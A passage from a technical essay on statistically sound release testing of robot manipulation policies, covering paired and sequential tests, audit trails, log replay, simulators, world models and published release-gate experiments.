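independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same layout. Take 300 clean episodes made up of 30 layouts tried 10 times each, with a correlation of 0.2. They count as about 107 episodes, and the upper bound on breakages rises from 1% to roughly 2.8%.

Making the trials representative is harder, because a tester can't detect a poor choice of situations by analysing the results. The best a developer can do is write down the mix of situations and draw test episodes from it at random. Snyder and colleagues did this when they tested two VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, on putting a carrot on a plate. They specified three starting positions for the carrot and an 80% chance that the counter held no other objects, then drew 100 set-ups. For a second test of Octo, they lowered that chance to 60%.

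For version 2.4, the list should match the warehouse's order records, including how full the bins are and how often jars stand next to bags. Even then, 300 clean picks in March aren't good evidence about the taller jars that arrive in June. Harmful events also tend to come from unusual situations, which rarely appear in a random sample.

### Running both versions on the same bins

Some layouts are hard for any version. If both versions attempt each layout, its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. Only the layouts on which one version succeeds and the other fails tell them apart. If d is the share of such layouts, the no-worse test on two equally good versions needs about

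n = 6.18 × d / δ²

layouts, each attempted once by both. When the two versions' results are unrelated, d is 0.18 at 90% success and the answer is again 445. When the versions tend to fail on the same layouts and d is 0.10, 247 layouts are enough.

Paired results also allow a simple exact test for whether one version is worse. Suppose the two versions get different results on 12 layouts, and version 2.3 succeeds on 10 of them. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds on any of these layouts, and version 2.3 would succeed on 10 or more of the 12 only 1.9% of the time.

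The order of the runs also matters. If version 2.3 runs in the morning and version 2.4 in the afternoon, changes in the light and the tester's fatigue can affect the comparison. Testers who know which version is running may place the jar in a slightly easier position for the version they prefer.

The most thorough published protocol against these problems comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (LBM Team, 2025) studied whether broad training helps a two-armed robot. The team trained a "large behavior model", the institute's name for a robot foundation model, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on single tasks. The team then compared the fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch on the same tasks.

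The team grouped the hardware trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the task once from the same starting layout, in random order, and the tester didn't know which policy was running. Between attempts, the tester moved the objects until the live camera image matched a stored image laid over it. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition on real robots and, with a few exceptions, 200 in simulation. In total, the evaluation used 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

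Testers scored each real run with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff then checked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs from this round and earlier ones. They disagreed with the original success label in 2.3% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3%. An error rate of 2.3% has little effect on a comparison with a 5-point margin if it affects both versions equally. It matters more when testing for rare harm, because one missed breakage turns a fail into a pass.

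Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned models beat those trained from scratch and needed only a third to a fifth of the task data to match their performance. Results on single tasks were much less certain. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the broad training, under familiar conditions, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on 3 and significantly worse on 1. The other 12 showed no significant difference, even with 200 trials per policy. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on 10 of the 16.

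The Toyota team concludes that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, which seems right to me. With 50 trials per version and success rates near 50%, a one-sided test has 80% power only when the gap is about 25 percentage points or more. After finishing the evaluations, the team also found that a coding error had scaled some training data with another source's statistics. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error had little effect under familiar conditions. Blind trials could not have revealed it, because they measure only the performance of whatever model is on the robot.

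Newer hardware studies use similar designs. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), every variant of a model runs from one starting condition, in random order, before anyone sets up the next condition, and the operator doesn't know which variant is running. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 trials of five policies in 28 blocks. Each block had one instruction and one layout, and each policy attempted it three times. The researchers also matched the random noise from which the policies generate their movements, which removes another source of luck. They dropped five further blocks before scoring because they couldn't reproduce the layouts reliably. Their confidence intervals treat the block as the unit, so three attempts at one layout don't count as three independent results.

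*ScaleEvals* (2026) tries to remove the human labour from testing. Five policies, including π0.5, each manipulate a set of objects behind acrylic barriers that keep them within the robot's reach, and software calls an operator only when the arm has a hardware problem. This could make it practical to run hundreds of episodes. But each attempt starts with the objects wherever the last one left them, so the episodes are not independent, and a clumsy policy may create harder starting positions for itself. Before using the ranking for a release decision, I would want it confirmed with every policy starting from the same object layouts.

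### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Stopping a test as soon as version 2.4 passes raises the chance of false approval, because each look at the results is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a pass. A developer who has planned 445 episodes per version can look after 90 without harm if the plan stays the same. If the developer instead stops at the first pass, five evenly spaced looks raise a nominal 5% chance of false approval to about 13%. Adding episodes after a narrow failure also raises the chance. Snyder and colleagues simulated a tester who applied a standard fixed-size test after every trial, up to 500, and the false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. In Yu's simulated gate, the rate of false promotions depended heavily on the promotion rule.

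A sequential test accounts in advance for repeated checks of the results. In Snyder and colleagues' STEP method, the tester first sets the error limit and the maximum number of trials. A computer then works out whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts at each stage. It makes the stopping regions as large as possible while keeping the total chance of a false verdict under the limit.

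The number of trials saved depends on how different the policies are. One experiment compared two checkpoints from a single towel-folding training run. The early one succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. When the gap is wide, a much higher maximum adds few trials. STEP would have reached a verdict after 19 trials of each checkpoint with a maximum of 50, or after 23 with a maximum of 500.

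The models' success rates were much closer on the carrot task. Octo succeeded in 68% of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76%, and no method reached a decision. If those were the true rates, even an idealised test designed using them would need about 500 trials of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In an earlier round of the carrot experiment, a fault kept the models' rotation commands from reaching the robot properly, but the tests still reached a decision in one comparison. That decision was statistically valid only for the faulty set-up.

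Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to partial credit, where each episode earns a score r between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of episodes, the tester updates it:

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)]

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, works like the size of a bet on the new version, and the tester can base it only on earlier results. If the new version is no better, X doesn't grow on average, whatever the bets. Since X also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the tester can check X after every episode and declare the new version better as soon as X reaches 20.

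N-SCORE asks whether the new version is better, but the tester can turn it into a no-worse test by adding the margin:

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old + δ)]

With success-or-failure scores, a 5-point margin and a constant ξ of 0.25, X grows by 1.25% when both versions succeed or both fail, and by about 26% when only version 2.4 succeeds. It shrinks by about 24% when only version 2.3 succeeds. If both versions succeed 90% of the time, independently of each other, X takes roughly 450 pairs on average to reach 20, so the tester saves no trials compared with the fixed plan. If version 2.4 succeeds 95% of the time instead, the average falls to roughly 150 pairs.

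Using existing records of more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Some of this reduction comes from partial credit, because a score for each completed step gives more information than a single pass or fail. Partial credit suits a developer who wants to know which version gets further through a long task. I would not use it for the jars, because a robot that finds, grasps and lifts a jar and then drops it would get most of the credit, even though dropping the jar is worse for the warehouse than never picking it up.

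### Twenty kinds of goods

Suppose the developer sorts the warehouse's goods into 20 groups and tests each for a significant drop in performance, with a 5% error rate per group. If versions 2.3 and 2.4 perform equally well in every group, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20 and tests each group at 0.25%. This makes false alarms rare, but the tests also miss more real drops unless the developer runs many more episodes.

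No-worse tests need no correction for the number of groups if version 2.4 must pass in all 20. A version that is 5 points worse on jars has only a 5% chance of passing the jar test, so its chance of passing all 20 is at most 5%. Snyder and colleagues were stricter than necessary when they set out to show that one model beat another on all three of their simulated tasks. They tested each task at 1% and claimed an overall error of 3%, but the true limit was 1%.

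With 80% power in each group and independent results, an equally good candidate would pass all 20 tests only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,100 episodes per version in every group, or more than 22,000 per version in total, which is too many to run by hand for a routine update. More practical options are to set wider margins for goods that can't break, use fewer and broader groups, and supplement real trials with simulated ones.

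Reporting only the overall average can hide an important regression. If success rises by 1 point in 19 groups and falls by 15 points on jars, the average over equal-sized groups still rises by 0.2 points. In the Toyota study, the fine-tuned model was better on average, but it succeeded at turning a cup upside down in simulation only 33.5% of the time, significantly less often than the model trained from scratch. In 89 of 200 episodes, the robot never left its starting position.

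Choosing among several candidates multiplies the comparisons again. Five policies make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. When the data settle one comparison, Badithela and colleagues reassign its share of the 5% error allowance to the comparisons that remain open. They also run more trials of the policies that are hard to tell apart. They report needing up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods. Simulated results can guide the initial allocation, and a misleading simulator wastes trials but doesn't invalidate the ranking.

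A checkpoint chosen because it scored highest needs a fresh test before release. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90% and each gets 50 episodes, the best score will be 96% on average. A developer who compared that 96% with version 2.3's record would see an improvement that came entirely from picking the luckiest checkpoint.

### Losses that add up across releases

A no-worse test permits small losses by design. With 445 episodes per version and a 5-point margin, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse than an incumbent that succeeds 90% of the time passes about 62% of the time, and one that is 2 points worse passes about 41% of the time. Each approved version then becomes the incumbent for the next comparison. Ten releases that each lose 1 point take the robot from 90% to 80%, even though each may have passed a properly run test. Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep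 when it occurs in trials that compare each new drug only with the last one approved.

To limit the loss that accumulates over successive releases, every candidate should also be required to be no more than 5 points worse than a fixed reference, such as version 2.0. Once the accumulated loss reaches 5 points, a candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test should still compare each candidate with the incumbent, because warehouse staff would notice a drop from 97% in version 2.4 to 90% in version 2.5 even if version 2.5 matched the reference. Testing three versions instead of two raises the total from 890 episodes to 1,335.

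The reference version has to run again in each test, on the same layouts as the candidate, because its old score came from other goods and perhaps another camera position. If version 2.0 used to succeed 90% of the time and now succeeds 84%, the warehouse or the robot has probably changed, and a candidate that also scores 84% has not regressed against it.

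## Recorded robot runs as regression tests

A robot produces episodes as a by-product of its normal work. The bin-picking robot makes thousands of picks a week under version 2.3, and the developer would much rather test version 2.4 on recordings of those picks than spend 30 hours on a test rig for every update. To serve as test evidence, the recordings have to form an audited trail, meaning a record of runs whose completeness, integrity and outcome labels someone has checked. For this robot, the trail needs at least the following.

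| Record | Why a later test needs it |
|---|---|
| Camera images with the time of capture | At 10 cm a second, an error of 100 milliseconds puts the hand 1 cm from where the image shows it |
| Joint positions and gripper force | The model takes the positions as input, and a camera can't show how hard the gripper squeezed |
| The exact instruction | A change of wording can change the behaviour |
| The model's output and the command the arm carried out | A difference between them points to scaling or the controller |
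| The start and end of every human intervention | Otherwise a worker's rescue counts as the robot's success |
| The outcome label and who or what assigned it | An auditor can check a sample of the labels |
| The root digest of the release package and the robot's calibration | Two robots running "2.3" may not be running the same thing |

This takes a lot of storage. *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes an open-source system for keeping such trails, reports an average of 72.6 MiB of raw data per run. At 10,000 picks, the warehouse would fill about three-quarters of a terabyte each week. If it can't keep everything, it should choose a random sampling rule in advance and store the known failures separately, so that nobody mistakes them for a typical week.

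### Edits, gaps and wrong labels

Someone who wanted version 2.4 approved could delete its worst runs or change a label from "dropped" to "placed". A hash chain makes such edits detectable. For each new record, the logging software computes a digest that also covers the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody changes the label of episode 212, the stored digest no longer matches the record. Recomputing that digest breaks the link to episode 213, so every later digest in the log has to be recomputed too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a small library that keeps this kind of digest chain for language models. Its verifier recomputes the digests from the start and reports the first mismatch.

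A chain alone gives limited protection. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every later digest, and anyone who cuts off the last 50 episodes leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An auditor can detect the cut only by knowing from another source where the log should end, although Ojewale and colleagues claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. They also suggest storing the log where records can be added but not changed, and anchoring it to an outside timestamping service. The robot could simply send its latest digest to a separate server every hour, so that an intruder could alter at most the last hour of records without causing a mismatch.

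These techniques protect what the software recorded, but they can't expose a run it never recorded or a label that was wrong from the start. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measured gaps in the records of software agents. Its system rejected all three kinds of tampering tested and captured every expected call to a model or tool. Yet across ten scenarios it recorded on average only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, because it did not yet capture some categories of event. Whoever holds the signing key can also sign a false record, as with signed test scores.

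To find missing runs, the warehouse needs a count from a system that the robot's developer doesn't control. If the order system lists 412 picks for a shift and the trail contains 397, someone has to account for the other 15. They may well be the worst ones, since a crash that stops the arm can also stop the recorder.

Wrong labels require a second look at the video. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and found that verdicts become less credible as they take fewer resources to produce and become more frequent. A person can judge nearly any task, but this takes time. Software can read directly from a simulator whether the jar is in the box, but on a real robot it has to infer this from cameras and other sensors.

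### How RoboLineage links runs to releases

RoboLineage uses AI models for much of the reviewing. It records the raw streams continuously, so a slow or failed AI review doesn't interrupt recording. After a run, a vision-language model examines selected images, especially those of the final state, and proposes an outcome and the phase in which any failure happened. Fixed rules then determine whether the run may enter the training data, and uncertain cases go to a person. If an operator overrules the software, RoboLineage keeps both decisions.

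Before training, RoboLineage freezes the list of chosen runs and their digests in a "dataset lock". The new checkpoint's record contains the checkpoint's digest, the lock and the parent version. Test results refer to that checkpoint, and a "deployment ticket" contains a recommendation to release it, hold it, roll back or collect more data. A person still has to approve and carry out the decision. For version 2.4, the developer could trace the decision from the ticket back to individual picks.

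The main evaluation covered 500 runs of 25 tasks. RoboLineage's outcome labels matched the experts' consensus in 96.0% of runs, close to the 97.0% agreement between the human annotators before they settled their differences. It placed failures in the right phase in 88.0% of cases. Of the 194 runs that the experts had rejected, it let four (2.1%) into the main training set. A vision-language model given only the videos got 78.4% of outcomes right and let in 16.0% of the rejected runs.

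As with the human labels in the Toyota study, errors at this rate have little effect on a comparison if they are equally common for both versions. They may be more common for version 2.4 if it fails in a new way that the AI reviewer doesn't recognise. In a breakage test, false alarms could outnumber real breakages. If 3 jars break in 300 picks and the reviewer mislabels 4% of the intact ones as broken, the report will contain about 12 false breakages. A person would have to watch every suspected breakage and a sample of the apparent successes.

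RoboLineage also cut two trained operators' active time per session from 130.2 minutes to 54.3, across 12 matched sessions of 30 runs each. Policies trained on its selections succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.1% for those trained on an expert's selections from the same runs. The experiments didn't measure how often a deployment ticket would have stopped a worse version, and the system has yet to run on a distributed fleet.

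### Replaying a recording to a new version

In open-loop replay, the developer feeds version 2.4 the recorded images, joint positions and instructions, and compares its output with the recorded actions. The test needs no robot, so it can't damage anything. It is good at finding gross faults such as swapped cameras or the wrong scaling file. It can also be used to check quantization. If the original and quantized versions of 2.4 receive the same inputs and starting noise, any large difference in their outputs must come from the conversion or the software running the quantized model.

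Replaying a recorded run has a basic flaw as a test of whether version 2.4 can pick up jars. Once version 2.4 would have acted differently from the recorded robot, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

Suppose the gripper opens to 100 mm and the jar is 80 mm wide, which leaves 10 mm on each side. Version 2.3 centred the gripper and lifted the jar. Version 2.4 would have placed it 8 mm to the left, which would still work, but at 12 mm one finger would come down on the lid. If version 2.4 gripped the jar 12 mm higher up, it would probably still lift it, yet replay would report the same 12 mm error in both cases.

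The next recorded image shows the gripper where version 2.3 put it, centred over the jar. Version 2.4 therefore never receives an image of what its own mistake would cause, such as a finger on the lid or a jar toppling against its neighbour. The test can miss small errors for the same reason. If version 2.4 drifts half a millimetre to the left at every step, each comparison shows a negligible difference, because each recorded image shows the gripper back on version 2.3's path. On the robot, 30 uncorrected steps would take the gripper 15 mm off course.

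A large discrepancy in replay therefore warrants investigation, but a small one does not justify approving the candidate. The same limitation applies to shadow deployment, where the candidate computes actions from live inputs while the incumbent still controls the robot.

### Why reweighting fails on long tasks

Statisticians can sometimes estimate one policy's success from another's records. They give more weight to episodes whose actions version 2.4 would have been more likely to take than version 2.3, and less weight to the others. For N recorded episodes, with sᵢ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

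estimated success = (1/N) Σ wᵢsᵢ

wᵢ = the product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | oₜ) / π_old(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that a policy assigns to action a after observation o, or the probability density if movements are continuous. The observation o includes any earlier observations the policy uses. The estimate is right on average, provided that version 2.3 had some chance of doing everything version 2.4 does. If version 2.3 never lifted a bag by its corner, reweighting its records cannot show how well that works.

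Even when this condition holds, long episodes produce extreme weights. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 17,000, and a ratio of 0.95 gives 0.000035, so one episode of the first kind would count as much as almost 500 million of the second.

Ratios that vary randomly around 1 partly cancel out, so small changes can be manageable. Suppose each step's ratio is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal probability. Then 300 recorded episodes are worth about 182 fresh ones, using the standard approximation of dividing the number of episodes by the average squared weight. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, they are worth less than one. Retraining can easily cause variation of that size. If a policy's movements scatter by about 5 mm around their average, shifting that average by 1 mm at every step is enough.

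Models such as π0.5, which refine random noise into a movement, also don't output the probability of an action directly, so the ratios take a lot of computation. Reweighting is more promising for single decisions, such as which bin to pick from first.

### Rebuilding the scene in a simulator

Testing the results of version 2.4's own actions requires an environment that responds to them. One option is to rebuild the recorded scene in a physics simulator. The developer takes the positions of the jars and bags from the first images, creates a 3D model of each object, and lets the new version act from there.

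Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this for a robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Software generated each 3D model from a single photograph, and the team scaled it to the object's real size. They copied the real cameras' calibration, the control frequency and the table's texture, and imported a 3D scan of the background. They then adjusted the lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation, which could make the simulator overstate the policy's real performance.

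Even after this work, a simulator can't reliably predict a single attempt. Real robots sometimes succeed and sometimes fail from the same starting position because the light or the object's placement differs slightly. Badithela and colleagues ran the simulated policy from 20 positions within a 2 cm square around each real position and averaged the scores to reduce this noise. Bags would be harder to rebuild in simulation than toy fruit because one photograph doesn't show how a bag folds or slips.

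### Learned video simulators

A learned video simulator, often called a world model, removes the need to build the scene by hand. It takes the current camera images and the robot's intended movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) made the largest comparison with real robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot data to predict the views of all four cameras on a two-armed robot. Eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy then attempted five tasks in simulation and on real robots, with more than 1,600 real trials. Under familiar conditions, the tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged each eight-second episode as a success or failure.

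The simulator ranked the eight versions well but underestimated their real success rates. The team also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the strongest version, the correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86. The team also calculated a rank error. For each condition, they took the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other condition that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. The average of these differences was 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

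A simulator can correlate highly with real results and still be too inaccurate for a release gate. If its success rates were exactly half the real ones, the correlation would be 1, but a real drop of 8 points would appear as 4 and fall within a 5-point margin. Correlations also tend to be high when the tested policies differ widely in performance, whereas an incumbent and its successor usually perform similarly.

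*PrimeSim* (2026) reports errors as well as correlations, though its reference is a conventional simulator, not real robots. The paper's world model correctly ranked eight policies with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%. Its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average and by at most 7.0. That would be accurate enough to discard weak checkpoints but not to enforce a 5-point margin. A second world model in the same test underestimated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Subtracting those errors from the reference rates puts the best of the three last.

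Other world models instead overestimate success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the models used for comparison often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. The paper's training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 points, again measured against a simulator. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made real tasks look easier than they were, although the study had only five real runs per task and policy. A likely cause is that robot training data contain many more successes than failures. Because the bias can go either way, a developer can't apply a standard correction.

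*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the strongest agreement with real robots so far. Six policies each ran in the same 90 real sessions. The world model received each session's first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.983, with a rank error of 0.002. This is good evidence that the world model can predict the results of known actions. A release test is harder, because version 2.4 would have to choose its actions from generated images, and one faulty image can lead to another.

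Simulator settings can also change how policies rank. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models that generated images in only two refinement steps, which saves computing time, ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on real robots. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, with four versions of a policy for each task. The most accurate model on one task wasn't necessarily the most accurate on the other.

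World models are particularly weak at simulating contact, which picking jars depends on. The Gemini Robotics Team gives an example in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. *Physical Canvas* (2026), which combines vision with touch, reports that additional training on the state of the scene raised the average correlation with real success from 0.602 to 0.885 across four contact tasks. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model used for testing should preserve the real risk profile as well as the success rates. A simulator that correctly predicts 90% success but never shows a jar breaking would be useless for the warehouse's breakage test.

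### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Badithela and colleagues offer a way to use an imperfect simulator without trusting it. Their method, SureSim, runs a policy in many simulated scenes and repeats a random selection of them on the real robot. The estimate is

real success ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the repeated scenes

Suppose version 2.4 scores 80% across 2,000 simulated scenes. In 60 of those scenes that the developer repeats on the robot, it scores 85% in reality and 78% in simulation. Adding this 7-point difference to the 80% gives an estimated real-world score of 87%. The method also gives a confidence interval that remains valid with few real trials and a biased simulator, provided the scenes are a random sample of those that matter.

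How much the simulator helps depends on how closely its scores follow the real ones from scene to scene. With very many simulations, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between real and simulated scores, so the simulator helps only if those differences vary less than the real scores do. When the real and simulated scores have the same spread, their correlation must be above 0.5.

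The experimental results are consistent with this. The first policy had learned to pick up only a tomato, and the team tested it on many other objects, using 60 real ones, each with a score averaged over five starting positions, and up to 700 additional simulated ones. The correlation was 0.72, and the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The team reports that getting an equally narrow interval took over 25% fewer hardware trials than with real trials alone. For a version of π0 fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the team left out the hardest starting position, π0 succeeded more consistently, the correlation dropped to −0.05, and using the simulator didn't reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

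This is a modest saving for the work of building a simulator. The developer can reuse the simulator for later releases, but not the correction, because the gap between simulation and reality varies with the policy. Version 2.4 therefore needs its own real trials, even if the developer has already measured the gap for version 2.3. The results also suggest that simulation helps least when a robot succeeds almost every time, as a mature product does. Badithela and colleagues propose trying the method with video simulators next, but those models have inconsistent biases, so the real trials would be just as necessary.

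### Turning an incident into a test

The most direct closed-loop test is to set up the recorded scene again and run the new version on the robot. The tester places each object where it appears in the first camera image. This works well for jars but poorly for bags, which crumple differently each time. The test is too slow for thousands of recorded picks, but it is well worth running for the few that ended badly.

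Suppose version 2.3 knocks over a jar while reaching for a clear bag beside it. The developer can turn this into a permanent test case:

1. Save the full record, starting well before the first visible error, with its digests and the release version. Ojewale and colleagues would add who investigated the incident, what evidence they used and what they decided.
2. Find out whether the model was at fault. If a loose camera bracket caused the accident, the test belongs in the robot's installation check.
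3. Define the starting scene and a result that anyone can check, such as "the bag is in the box and the jar is still upright".
4. Run version 2.3 in the rebuilt scene until the failure happens again. If it never does, the scene lacks whatever caused it.
5. Create variations with other jars, positions and lighting, so that a developer can't pass by fixing one arrangement.
6. Run all of them on every later candidate.

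Each scene needs several attempts, because a version that still knocks over the jar 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single attempt.

Incident scenes also give a new version an unfair advantage. Suppose versions 2.3 and 2.4 each fail at random in 10% of attempts at any scene. If the developer collects scenes in which version 2.3 failed, version 2.4 will succeed in about 90% of them, which looks like a huge improvement over version 2.3's recorded success rate of zero. But version 2.3 would also succeed about 90% of the time if the developer ran it again in the same scenes.

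### Situations missing from the logs

Version 2.3's logs contain only the situations that version 2.3 reached. If it always approached jars from above, the logs have no example of a sideways approach that pushed a jar into its neighbour. Staff behaviour also biases the logs. Because version 2.3 handled clear bags badly, the warehouse may have sent most of them to human pickers, leaving few examples of the goods that the developer built version 2.4 to handle. Where workers stepped in early, the logs show the rescue but not the accident it prevented. The developer therefore needs new scenes based on the order records as well as the recorded runs.

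A test suite also loses value once developers train on it, which can happen with good intentions because recorded failures are useful training material. RoboLineage uses failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next. Planning with the history of earlier rounds raised its final success rate at stacking cubes from 70.0% to 83.3%, measured in a separate final test of 60 trials per run. Testing on the failures that guided data collection would not have shown whether the robot had improved generally or only on those failures.

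*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers build robot benchmarks, includes a check for this kind of leakage. With a dataset lock, software can compare the digests of the training runs with those of the test runs and flag any overlap. But digests match only for exact copies, so this comparison would miss two recordings of the same bin made ten seconds apart, even though their content is almost the same. The developer should therefore assign whole incidents or whole days to either training or testing before anyone looks at the results.

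Lai and colleagues also include rotating hidden tests and tracking versions in the work of maintaining a benchmark. A simulator update can change the scores of an unchanged policy, so every result needs to list the simulator version. The warehouse could hide some scenes from the developer and replace some of them each quarter with scenes from recent orders. Retired scenes can stay in the suite to catch old faults that return, but once a developer has trained on them, success on them is little evidence of how the robot will handle unfamiliar jars.

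## Experiments with release gates on robot skills

A release gate can mistakenly approve a version that is worse than the current version or reject one that is at least as good. Three studies from 2026 measured how often these errors happen by running complete gates on simulated robots only. In each study, the people who designed the gate also designed the test.

### Four checks before a new skill goes live

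Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested the most elaborate gate in *Governed Capability Evolution*. Their robot uses a fixed planner that calls separate skill modules for grasping, aligning and placing, rather than a single VLA. Each module comes with a file that describes its inputs, permissions and ways of recovering from failure. Software runs four checks on every new version of a module. The examples below apply these checks to the bin-picking robot.

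| Check | What it establishes | A fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The rest of the robot's software can still call the new version | It expects a third camera that the robot doesn't have |
| Permissions (the paper calls this policy compatibility) | The operator's rules cover everything the new version may do | It asks for direct control of the motors |
| Behaviour | Success, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries stay close to the incumbent's | It retries failed grasps far more often |
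| Recovery | The robot can still stop safely, fall back or return to the old version | It removes the point at which the arm can safely pause |

A candidate that passes goes into a sandbox, an isolated simulation with added noise, delays and tool failures. It then runs in shadow deployment while the incumbent version keeps control of the robot. After activation, software monitors the new version and restores the old one if performance drifts. The thresholds depend on the setting, so a candidate that is acceptable in simulation may be unacceptable near people.

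The paper uses a hypothetical example to show why a release gate is needed in addition to limits on single actions. A new grasping module closes the gripper with 40% more force and skips an alignment check. Every action stays below the force limit, so a filter that screens actions one at a time allows them all. But only a comparison with the old version reveals that anomalies have risen from 5% to 18% and that the rollback procedure relied on the skipped check.

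To test the screening, Qin and colleagues made six harmless and eight faulty versions of each of the three skills. The checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 harmless ones. The test is smaller than it appears, because the researchers applied the same eight faults to every skill and the scores were identical. The six faulty versions that passed contained one of two mild faults, each repeated across the three skills. One of these faults raised the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points, just under the threshold of 5.

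The recovery check blocked no versions at this stage, because every version scored at least 0.97 against a threshold of 0.80. When the researchers loosened all the thresholds by 10%, the gate blocked 37.5% of faulty versions, down from 75%. When they tightened the thresholds by 10%, it blocked 100% and still refused no harmless version. The 75% therefore reflects how close the planted faults lay to the thresholds more than how many real faults such a gate would stop.

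### What the gate cost in performance

The main experiment compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds, with 15 random seeds. These are the averages for the last round:

| | No upgrades | Install every candidate | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes with a rule violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

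The 60% almost certainly means that 9 of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version in use, because its standard deviation of 49 points matches runs that each score either 0 or 100. The difference from the gated runs is statistically significant (p = 0.003).

The difference in success is less certain. The success rate was 5.5 points lower with the gate than with every candidate installed, with a 95% interval from 11.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher. Qin and colleagues sensibly read this as a real but modest reduction, and estimate that confirming it would take 25 to 30 seeds. They also conclude that the gate preserves most of the benefit of upgrading, but their results don't support this. Installing every candidate raised success by 7.4 points over making no upgrades, while the gate raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. Some of the missing gain may not be worth having, because a faulty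 version can succeed more often by taking risks that the operator would not accept.

In another of the paper's experiments, the gate stopped every faulty version across three settings, but it may also have refused many good upgrades. The paper reports a "false-accept rate" of 54.4% in simulation, rising to 64.4% in spaces shared with people. It defines this rate as the share of faulty versions that the gate let through, which should be zero if the gate stopped them all. The paper attributes the rise to stricter settings refusing more candidates, including harmless ones. If the figure is instead the share of harmless candidates refused, the gate refused more than half of them.

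These results may also involve little or no simulated physics. The paper describes a PyBullet simulation and says evaluating one candidate in it takes 2 to 5 seconds. But its timing table lists 89 milliseconds for a full run of the upgrade experiment with one seed, so at least the timed run can't have included physics simulation.

### Shadow runs and rollback

Of the regressions that the sandbox or the shadow runs detected, 40% appeared only in the shadow runs. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, where a skill keeps repeating a failed attempt. The shadow runs found eight of these per seed, along with 17 cases of drift towards the limits of the module's permissions that the sandbox had missed. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to live timing and richer inputs.

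Removing the shadow stage raised unsafe activations from zero to 6.2%, and removing the sandbox raised them to 12.5%. The researchers mostly calculated these figures from logs of the full system rather than running the reduced versions. They did run two of the reduced versions, including the one without a shadow stage, and got results within 2 percentage points of the calculated ones.

This set-up would be hard to copy in a warehouse. One arm can't carry out two versions' actions at once, so the shadow version in the study acted in a parallel simulator. For the bin-picking robot, the developer would have to keep a simulated bin matched to the real one, or else let version 2.4 compute actions that the robot never carries out. Without a simulator, the developer could easily miss unstable retrying, because version 2.4 would receive only the results of version 2.3's grasps.

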